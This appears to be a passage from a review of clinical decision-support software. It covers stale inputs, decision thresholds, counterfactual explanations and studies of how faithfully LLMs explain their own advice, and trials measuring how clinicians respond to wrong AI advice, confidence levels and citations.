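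Tools made for literature searches don't necessarily do better. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't answer all five correctly for any paper. SciSpace included retracted papers in its topic overviews without a warning in eight of 15 cases. The tests ran from June to September 2025, so newer or paid versions may do better.

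In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers wrote 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted work in 74 of its answers, Grok 3 in 53, and DeepSeek in only one. DeepSeek may have done well because it didn't find the papers, rather than because it detected the retractions.

Before showing a source, the software can check it for retraction notices without an LLM by looking up its identifier in PubMed or Crossref. It can then display the date of that check.

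### Models that lose accuracy over time

Statistical models can also become less accurate over time, even if nobody changes them. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals and tracked their performance for nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. Regression models drifted more than random forests and neural networks.

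A hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed that the model increasingly overestimated risk, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Doctors who acted above a fixed risk threshold would have treated more and more patients whose true risk was below it.

A hospital's patients can also change suddenly. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a sepsis model that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was producing spurious alerts. Doctors could have learned from the end date of the training data that the model predated COVID-19, but not how badly it was performing. They would need the date and result of the last local check to judge its performance, and both belong beside the training date.

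### Which old values to flag

Whether to flag a measurement should depend on how close it is to a cutoff as well as how old it is. A rule based only on age, such as flagging anything more than a year old, would flag the 14-month-old weight of 58 kg, but also an equally old weight of 95 kg, which is very unlikely to have fallen to 60 kg. It would not flag the nine-day-old creatinine of 1.4, although a rise of only 0.1 would reach the label's cutoff.

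Age matters only because it gives a value time to change, and the change matters only if it could affect the advice. A better rule is to flag a value that could plausibly have crossed a cutoff since someone recorded it. If x is the recorded value, c is the cutoff, and d is the largest plausible change over that time, the software flags the value when

|x − c| ≤ d

Suppose data from similar patients suggest that weight could change by 6 kg in 14 months and creatinine by 0.2 mg/dL in nine days. These figures are only for illustration.

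| Recorded value | Distance from cutoff | Plausible change | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 58 kg, 14 months old | 2 kg | 6 kg | Yes |
| Creatinine 1.4 mg/dL, nine days old | 0.1 mg/dL | 0.2 mg/dL | Yes |
| Another patient's weight, 95 kg, 14 months old | 35 kg | 6 kg | No |

The software should then try the plausible values together, because the label counts criteria. At age 79, the possibilities are:

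| Weight now | Creatinine now | Criteria met | Correct dose today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 kg | 1.4 | 1 | 5 mg |
| 63 kg | 1.4 | 0 | 5 mg |
| 58 kg | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 mg |
| 63 kg | 1.5 | 1 | 5 mg |

An outdated weight does no harm today, but it could later. If the patient really weighs 63 kg and creatinine reaches 1.5, software that still uses 58 kg will wrongly halve the dose, which would give less protection against stroke than the label intends. The two flags therefore need different messages:

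> The creatinine result of 1.4 mg/dL is nine days old, and a small rise could halve today's dose. The recorded weight of 58 kg is 14 months old. It does not affect today's dose by itself, but the patient needs to be reweighed before anyone relies on "what would change the advice".

A statistical model may have a threshold only for the final risk, with no cutoffs for individual inputs. In that case, the developer can rerun the model with the old value raised and lowered by d, and flag the value if the risk crosses the threshold.

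Choosing d is the difficult part. Developers can estimate it from pairs of measurements taken the same time apart in similar patients, for instance by using the range that covers 95% of the changes. A wider range catches more outdated values but also produces more flags that clinicians will ignore. The range should also widen after events that make change more likely. Creatinine can rise quickly during an acute illness, so a result from before a hospital admission is less reliable than an equally old one from a stable period.

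A yes-or-no fact such as "takes no ritonavir" has no distance from a cutoff. The software can flag this kind of fact if, since a clinician last confirmed it, there has been an event that might have changed it, such as a hospital stay or a prescription from another clinic.

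## What would change the advice

For the apixaban patient, the software would halve the dose if creatinine reached 1.5 mg/dL or the patient turned 80. The halved dose would then be correct because the software applies the rule in the drug's label.

In other systems, the facts that change the advice can differ from the facts that should change it. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted health-care costs, so a change that raised a patient's expected bills could raise the score even if the patient was no sicker. Conversely, if a dosing program has no input for other drugs, starting ritonavir changes the right dose of apixaban but not the program's advice.

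A clinician deciding what to do next mostly needs to know which new fact would make different care appropriate, and decision thresholds help with this. Someone checking the software needs to know which inputs change its output, which counterfactual explanations help to show.

### Deriving the decision threshold

A doctor may have to decide whether to give a treatment that helps people who have a disease and only harms people who don't, without being sure whether the patient has it. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from Burkina Faso, traces the idea of a treatment threshold for such cases to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer.

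Let p be the probability of disease. B is the benefit of treatment to someone with the disease, and H is its harm to someone without it. On average, treating gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H, so it is the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. *The threshold model revisited* starts from four values, one for each combination of treated or untreated and diseased or healthy. B is then the difference treatment makes to people with the disease, and H is the difference it makes to people without it. The units don't matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H).

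If H is 1 and B is 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Software that estimates a patient's probability of disease at 14% should therefore recommend treatment.

Now suppose a test is available with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it is positive in 90% of people with the disease, and a specificity of 60%, meaning that it is negative in 60% of people without it. Among 1,000 patients like this one, the results would be:

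| Result | Disease | No disease | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 126 | 344 | 126/470 = 27% |
| Negative | 14 | 516 | 14/530 = 2.6% |

A negative result lowers the probability to below 10% and reverses the advice, while a positive result raises it to 27% and leaves the advice unchanged. The field should therefore list "negative test result" rather than just "test result".

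### Which test is worth ordering

A test can affect the decision only if at least one of its results would move the probability across the threshold. A second test with the same specificity but a sensitivity of 50% would leave this patient at 12% after a negative result and 17% after a positive one. The doctor would treat either way, so this test would not help with the decision, although it provides some information about the disease.

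With the same figures, treating all 1,000 patients gives a net benefit of 140 × 9 − 860 × 1 = 400 units. Treating only those who test positive on the better test gives 126 × 9 − 344 × 1 = 790. The gain is 0.39 units per patient, so the test is worth doing if its risks, cost and delay add up to less than about two-fifths of the harm of treating one healthy person.

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) turned this into a rule with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without a test above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between. If the test in the example were free and harmless, the thresholds would be about 5% and 40%. Any risk or cost from the test brings them closer together.

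Many tests return a number that counts as positive or negative depending on a chosen cut-off. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and that a model with one fixed cut-off recommends too little testing. For these tests, the explanation field could replace the word "negative" with the test value at which the advice would change.

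### If the 14% is wrong

All of this takes the 14% at face value. If the software is poorly calibrated, the field can name the wrong result:

| True probability | Right decision before the test | After a negative | After a positive | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Don't treat | 1.4% | 16% | A positive result |
| 14% | Treat | 2.6% | 27% | A negative result |
| 45% | Treat | 12% | 65% | Neither result |

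At a true probability of 8%, the original advice was wrong, and the doctor should start treatment only if the test is positive. At 45%, a negative result would wrongly lead the doctor to stop treatment. The same error matters less away from the thresholds. If the software gives 70% and the true probability is 76%, neither the advice nor the field changes. A hospital auditing the system should therefore look most closely at patients near the thresholds.

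The formula also assumes that the disease is either present or absent when the doctor decides, but a stroke score for atrial fibrillation predicts a future event that the drug is meant to prevent. *The threshold model revisited* shows that the classic formula doesn't apply in such cases, because it counts the outcome twice, in the probability and in the benefit. For a stroke score, the benefit of treatment depends on the patient's risk multiplied by the share of strokes the drug prevents, and the developer has to weigh that benefit against the harm to everyone who takes the drug.

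### Searching for the smallest change

Many systems have no published rule or simple threshold for each input. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining them with counterfactuals, which do not require anyone to understand the system's internal calculations. A program searches for the smallest change to the input that produces a different output. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, write this as

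x′ = arg min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the patient's record, x′ is an altered record, f is the system, and d measures the distance between the two records. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A counterfactual might be that the model would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110.

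To find the smallest change, the program must compare a year of age with a milligram of creatinine. Wachter and colleagues divided each change by a measure of how much that input typically varies. Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance, which divides each change by the input's full range and averages the results over all the inputs.

Sometimes several equally small changes would each alter the advice. Suppose the ages in the apixaban software's records span 50 years and the creatinine values span 5 mg/dL. One more birthday and a 0.1 mg/dL rise in creatinine are then each 1/50 of their range, so they are tied by Gower's distance. A program that returns only one answer might choose the birthday, and the doctor would not learn that a repeat blood test could change today's dose. Software should show every answer that is about as small as the smallest, or at least those a clinician can check.

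**Impossible changes.** For an 80-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and takes 2.5 mg, a search for the smallest change that would raise the recommended dose to 5 mg may return an age of 79. Developers can stop the search from lowering a patient's age or erasing a past stroke. They should still run it without such limits when they audit the system, because a recommendation that changes with the patient's recorded ethnicity, for no medical reason, is a sign of bias.

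**Linked variables.** Software often stores creatinine alongside an estimate of kidney function calculated from it. If the search raises creatinine but leaves the estimate alone, the result describes a patient who can't exist. Recalculating the estimate after every change solves this, but other links have no formula. A drug might bring the 60-year-old's blood pressure down to 110, but if the model was trained mostly on people who had that pressure without treatment, his real risk may fall by less than his predicted risk. A doctor shouldn't read the counterfactual as a promise about treatment, because it only shows how the model's prediction changes when its inputs change.

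### Testing what an LLM says would change its advice

An LLM can write a counterfactual without any search, but the result, like its list of assumptions, is only generated text. A developer can test these counterfactuals over many cases by making each stated change in the record, running the case again, and counting how often the advice changes.

The second run needs a new session. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that a model may give the opposite answer in the original conversation only because an earlier prompt asked for it. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that keeping the earlier messages in the context had a large effect on the second answer.

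As with assumptions, the test needs a control change that should not affect the advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on whether a patient could self-manage, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. When rewriting a case did not change the physicians' majority recommendation, the physicians' performance changed by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, but the models' performance still fell substantially. If the stated change alters the advice in 60% of cases and harmless rewording alters it in 15%, about a quarter of the apparent successes could be noise.

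A statement can also pass the test and still mislead. If an LLM's output states that a creatinine of 2.0 would halve the apixaban dose, the dose will fall at 2.0, but it would already have fallen at 1.5. The developer should also check a value just short of the stated one.

### Too much change or too little

Mayne and colleagues measured both errors in seven LLMs, using a simplified heart-disease task. They gave each model all 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked each model to alter a patient's details so that its own answer would change, first by any amount and then by as little as possible. The table shows the results for five of the models. Overshoot is the average distance beyond the smallest change that would have worked, as a share of the full range, and covers only successful attempts.

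| Model | Any change: answer changed | Overshoot | Smallest change: answer changed | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 34% | 19% | 0.5% |
| o3 | 100% | 50% | 32% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 47% | 23% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 91% | 30% | 25% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 19% | 32% | 1.0% |

When the models didn't have to find the smallest change that would alter the answer, they made changes so large that they were bound to work. In about a third of these cases, o3 moved the patient to an extreme of the range. When the models had to find the smallest change, most of their changes were too small. A doctor who relied on the models' statements of the smallest change needed would often expect the advice to change when it wouldn't.

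In a separate test, o3 correctly identified the nearest of four records in all 1,000 trials, so the arithmetic was not the main obstacle. DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer in the 30 reasoning transcripts the team read from a similar task on house prices. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on that task only from 21% to 23%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

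Larger models seem better at identifying what would change their answers in some tasks. Kalyvas and colleagues had ten open models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences, and each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between general ability and performance. The tasks may explain the difference, because swapping "terrible" for "great" will usually reverse a review's rating, but a blood pressure reading contains no such word. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking models to identify their key reasons first made the edits look more sensible to people but less likely to change the answer. A developer who judged such statements by how sensible they looked could therefore choose the worse prompt.

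### Tests on medical cases

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to edit each of 150 medical exam questions so that a particular wrong option became correct, using the smallest realistic change. Only 25.3% of the 900 attempts succeeded. MedGemma 27B did best, at 63.3%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.0% of its attempts, although it had answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly.

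In one success, the question was about a heparin loading dose for a 50 kg patient. The dose was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, and MedGemma doubled the weight to 100 kg to reach 3,000. This correctly describes how the dose depends on weight, but a patient's weight would not double between visits. The example would be more useful as a warning about units, because recording this patient's 110 lb as 110 kg would lead to an even larger overdose. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a patient with inflamed bowels from male to female, and its answer stayed the same. In more than half of the failures, the model similarly made a plausible change that did not affect the answer.

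The 25.3% probably understates what LLMs could do in an explanation field. The researchers set the target as the first option that differed from the model's answer, even if it was medically remote, and then counted large changes as failures. An explanation field can use the closest alternative. But other LLMs, not clinicians, judged whether the changes were plausible, so the figure could be too high or too low.

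*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested LLM systems that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. When a system rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record to remove the stated obstacles and ran the system again. The decision changed in 27% to 65% of cases, depending on the system. For one system, the rate was 49% with its ordinary prompt and 58% when the prompt explicitly asked what would have to change.

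LLMs wrote and checked the edits, so some were faulty. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample to be valid. Even if none of the faulty edits changed the decision, the 58% would rise only to about 72%. The records were synthetic, and the team tested only changes from ineligible to eligible.

The same paper proposes a way to avoid the problem. In its system, VERDICT, an LLM translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical statements, and a conventional program makes the decision. That program also finds the fewest facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. Making those changes to the translated record always reverses it, just as the apixaban cutoffs always work in software that applies the label. The program's answers can still be wrong about the patient. VERDICT's decision differed from the reference answer in 59 of 363 cases, and 31 of those differences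 came from how it filled in missing information.

LLMs can also fail to change their advice when they should. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, the study with the tramadol example, tested models on 89 linked pairs of cases. On average, the models got both cases right in only 20% of pairs, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48%. The models were better at adding a warning when a safety rule started to apply (58% correct) than at withdrawing one when the rule did not apply (37%). When they failed to withdraw a warning, 86% of their responses still mentioned the changed fact, so mentioning a fact is poor evidence that it affected the advice.

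Explanations can also omit facts that strongly affect the answer. For one exam question in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a Claude model's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, although that fact had the largest effect on its answers. Some changes that ought to raise doubts have little effect. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models altered medical evidence, some of it unsafe or contrary to common sense, and their answers largely stayed the same.

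### When the patient wants something different

A patient's values, as well as new medical facts, can be a proper reason to change advice. The threshold depends on how much the benefits and harms matter, and patients differ about that. If the patient with a 14% probability of disease minds the harm of treatment twice as much, H is 2 and the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 9), or 18%. Treatment is no longer the right choice, but a positive test would now change the decision by raising the probability to 27%.

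*Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations*, a review of clinical guidelines, describes a proposal by Quanstrum and Hayward to use two thresholds for this reason. Doctors would recommend treatment above the upper one and advise against it below the lower one, whatever the patient's preferences. Between them, the choice would depend on the patient, and the evidence might be too uncertain for a general recommendation. If H could reasonably be anything from 0.5 to 2 in the example, the thresholds would be 5% and 18%, and the patient at 14% would fall between them.

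A patient's preference may be relevant to one recommendation but not to another. A patient who is very afraid of bleeding may have a good reason to decline apixaban, but that fear is not one of the label's criteria for halving the dose.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether LLMs respond to patients' preferences. Four models received a cancer case and a heart case, each with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings of how aggressive their own advice was, on a scale of 1 to 5, moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (The paper also describes this as 3% to 7%, which doesn't match its own index.) The advice moved in the expected direction from 62.5% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro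 to 100% for DeepSeek-R1.

A small shift isn't necessarily a mistake, because some preferences shouldn't change the treatment much, but failing to shift in the right direction is harder to excuse. Basu also asked GPT-5.2 to describe how its advice would differ if the patient held the opposite values, which is very close to what this field requires. On the heart case, its advice then shifted more, but no more often in the right direction. The pilot study had only two cases, one run per condition and no clinicians rating the advice, so its results can't be used to rank the models.

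When the software knows the threshold, it can calculate the effect of a preference and doesn't need an LLM to guess it. At a probability of 14%, treatment stops being worthwhile once H is above about 1.5. The field for that patient could contain this:

> Treatment is recommended because the probability of disease is 14%, above the treatment threshold of 10%. The advice would reverse if a test came back negative, or if the patient minds the harms of treatment at least 1.5 times as much as assumed.

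## Trials that showed clinicians confidence levels or citations

To find out whether confidence levels or citations help clinicians tell good advice from bad, researchers have to give clinicians some advice that is wrong and count how often they follow it. Developers can check whether a confidence level is calibrated, or whether a citation supports its claim, without involving clinicians, but those checks don't measure the effect on clinicians' judgment.

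### Wrong advice with nothing to explain it

The best-known experiment of this kind is a 2023 study of mammography by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and place each in a BI-RADS category, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a category that supposedly came from an AI system, and some of these suggestions were deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often the radiologists chose the correct category:

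| Experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. No group read without suggestions, so some of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions could come from the benefit of right ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below an unaided baseline in a simulation with 223 health professionals.

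*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial of physicians trained in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and despite their training, the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The physicians who didn't consult it presumably diluted the effect. The trial compared flawed advice only with error-free advice, so it doesn't show how the flawed group would have done with no advice.

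Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement. The paper's own study gave physicians suggestions during the consultation and also found signs of over-reliance.

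*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that underlines autism-related behaviors in a child's record and suggests a diagnosis. When the tool was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time, compared with 67% for clinicians who had finished their training. This fits the pattern in mammography, but it is poor evidence by itself because, judging from the published percentages, the trainees made only four decisions with wrong advice and the trained clinicians six.

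### Why better-placed trust may not improve accuracy

In principle, a confidence level could prevent some of these mistakes. A doctor could follow the advice when confidence is high and rely on her own judgment when it is low.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested the effect of showing a model's confidence to 72 online workers. Each worker made 40 predictions from census data about whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's information, then chose between their answer and the AI's. Some workers also saw how many times out of ten the model was correct "on individuals similar to this one". In some conditions, workers had to decide whether to delegate to the AI without seeing its prediction.

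Workers who saw no confidence level relied on the AI about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw one relied on the AI much more when its confidence was above 80% and slightly less when it was below 60%, even when they couldn't see the prediction. Seeing the confidence level therefore shifted their trust in the right direction but did not make their final answers more accurate.

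The likely reason is that the people and the AI found the same cases difficult. When the AI was confident, the workers usually agreed with it already, so greater trust changed few answers. When it was unsure, their own answers were no better. For example, suppose an AI is right in 54 of 60 cases where it is confident and in 22 of 40 where it is not:

| Doctor's own accuracy in the 40 doubtful cases | Always follows the AI | Follows it only when it is confident |
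|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 right | 54 + 20 = 74 right |
| 70% | 76 right | 54 + 28 = 82 right |

The confidence level improves the second doctor's results because she knows something the AI doesn't. In the apixaban example, the patient might have mentioned starting ritonavir. The first doctor uses the confidence level in the same way but does slightly worse than if she had ignored it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage over the AI by withholding marital status from it, but this made no significant difference to how much the workers relied on it. With only nine people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

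*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) tested people on cases from three datasets about credit, income and students' performance. They were more accurate with the AI's prediction than without it. Also showing them the prediction's uncertainty improved accuracy further, but this gain was much smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their own answers also matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty.

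### Confidence and risk figures in clinical tasks

People may fail to use what they know even when it could correct the AI. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested ways of presenting an AI's uncertainty about images of possible skin cancer. Participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Their accuracy rose on every case the AI got right and fell on every case it got wrong. Working alone, more than half of the participants had correctly classified two of the three cases that the AI got wrong. They had the complementary knowledge that the online workers lacked, but some of them switched to wrong answers when they used the AI.

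A percentage can also mislead because it expresses something other than confidence in the advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk and a statement interpreting it. Every case had one version with a reasonable estimate and another with an estimate wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of the two.

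| Residents | Correct management, reasonable estimate | Correct management, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (years 1–3) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (years 4–5) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In the malignant cases, early-stage residents fell from 23 correct decisions out of 25 to 12 out of 25. Advanced residents were much better at recognizing the wrong estimates. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when it was reasonable and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for early-stage residents.

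The residents saw the patient's probability of cancer, so a low figure for a malignant case looked reassuring and gave no sign that the software might be wrong. Every resident saw an estimate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the percentage from that of the interpretation beside it. The errors were also large, and advanced residents might do worse with subtler ones.

Doctors' own confidence is a poor substitute for a confidence level from the software. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists looking for early cancer in videos of Barrett's esophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes. The AI marked suspicious areas but gave no confidence level. When the endoscopists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, their average confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.2 on a scale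 from 0 to 9. When they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one, it rose from 2.8 to 3.8, although they made only 31 such changes and the rise was not statistically significant.

The two measures of reliance can also be calculated from the paper's counts. The endoscopists adopted correct advice in 86 of 240 cases (36%) and resisted wrong advice in 50 of 70 (71%), so they were much more likely to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice.

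The display gave an accidental sign of uncertainty, because the colored marking sometimes stayed on the screen and sometimes came and went. The marking was steady for 82% of the changes to a right diagnosis and 38% of the changes to a wrong one. Roser and colleagues suggest testing whether an explicit confidence level would influence doctors' decisions.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests a confidence display alongside flawed LLM advice. The trial randomized 72 AI-trained physicians, who judged six cases alongside suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the intervention shows physicians the model's baseline accuracy and a color-coded confidence signal for each case. Because physicians receive both together, the trial can measure their combined effect but not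 the effect of the confidence signal alone.

### Accuracy on similar past cases

The software could instead show how often it was right in similar cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for physicians, based on a controlled study with 272 participants. The original study, reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), recruited US adults online and had them predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, so it did not test clinicians or medical decisions.

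To produce the figure, the team trained a decision tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The tree grouped people by characteristics that the AI also used, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for each person's group, such as 82.5%. Each participant judged 40 people, and the AI was right about 32 of them (80%).

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
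| AI recommendation | 79.0% |
| Recommendation and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Recommendation and confidence level | 82.5% |
| Recommendation, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. Gurney and colleagues conclude that stating the overall accuracy "did not improve decisions at all". That is a little too strong, because the estimated gain over no AI was 1.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from a loss of about two points to a gain of about five. Still, the finding makes sense, because an overall figure of 80% is the same for every case.

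The study gives weaker support for choosing similar-case accuracy over a confidence level, because the confidence group scored slightly higher. The two displays are also closely related, since Zhang and colleagues had described their confidence level to participants as the model's accuracy on similar individuals.

The original results suggest the opposite of Gurney and colleagues' further claim that the similar-case figure was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that the extra information gave a useful warning for four and false reassurance for the other four. The table below compares the odds of following the AI between people who saw the extra information and people who saw only the recommendation. A ratio above 1 means those who saw the extra information followed the AI more.

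| AI's recommendation | With confidence level | With similar-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Wrong, with a low figure | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, with a high figure | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Both displays made people more likely to follow a wrong recommendation if the figure beside it was high. This effect seemed smaller for similar-case accuracy than for the confidence level, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all eight wrong recommendations, neither display significantly changed how often people followed them. Accuracy improved mostly because people followed correct recommendations more often.

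*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that telling people which kinds of cases an AI fails on improved their accuracy in some non-clinical tasks. Often this was because they relied on the AI more in the other cases, where it was more accurate, rather than because they corrected its failures.

Participants in the income study found out after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn how much to trust the figures. A doctor may wait months to find out, or never find out. Behzad and colleagues also recruited the group without AI separately, rather than randomly assigning participants to work with or without it.

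The idea is still worth testing on clinicians, especially because a hospital that audits its software already has some of the data. At hospital B in the earlier audit, the display could show "correct in 60 of 100 recommendations with this label at this hospital", which would warn doctors much better than "high (92%)". But if the hospital grouped together patients who differ in an important way, the figure could lead doctors to trust the very recommendations they should doubt.

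### CORA and its citations

Chanda and colleagues examined the effect of citations in their preprint on CORA. The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on dermatology in three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. CORA's answer appeared with the passages it cited, and the physician rated whether each passage supported it.
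3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

The display highlighted relevant sentences in each passage but hid the name of the source, so that physicians would judge the text and not the reputation of a guideline. The physicians never learned whether CORA was right. They made 736 decisions in total:

| | Right with CORA | Wrong with CORA |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | 498 | 23 |
| **Wrong alone** | 110 | 105 |

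The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. CORA helped them correct 110 errors, but they also made 23 new ones. By the paper's counts, 17 of the new errors followed wrong advice from CORA. In the other six, the physician changed a correct answer even though CORA had given the same one.

The physicians would have done even better if they had always copied CORA, whose answers were right in 87.5% of the decisions. Blind copying still wouldn't be a good policy in a clinic, because the researchers used only questions for which CORA had found passages it rated as sufficient, and it won't find such passages for every patient.

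Overall, physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 64.6%. These averages hide a large difference between advice that seemed to have support and advice that didn't:

| Physician's rating of the citations | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

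Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the wrong answer.

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. Among these disagreements, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) where a citation seemed supportive and in 50 of 75 (67%) where none did. But physicians gave this apparent support too much weight, both when accepting advice and when rejecting it. They rejected correct advice 33 times when they saw no support for it, about twice as often as they accepted wrong advice that seemed to have support. Chanda and colleagues stress that accepting wrong advice is a safety risk, because the patient would have been better off if the doctor had not used the software.

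### What the CORA study leaves open

No physician saw CORA's answers without citations, so the 11.8-point gain could have come from the answers alone. Some of it might also have come from looking at each question twice. No group had textbooks or an ordinary search tool for comparison.

Physicians also rated the level of support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer; the researchers didn't assign it. A physician who already found a wrong answer persuasive may have rated the passage as more supportive, then switched because of the answer, not the passage. The same association would then appear even if the citations had no influence.

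The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 17.2% to 52.6% with apparent support and 79.2% to 100% without it. These ranges are so far apart that chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true difference could be much smaller than 57 percentage points.

Sources may truly have supported some of CORA's wrong answers, although Chanda and colleagues argue that none could have. Most questions in the collection came from Indian medical entrance exams, while CORA searched European guidelines and a textbook. If a guideline disagreed with the exam's answer key, a physician who followed the guideline would have counted as misled.

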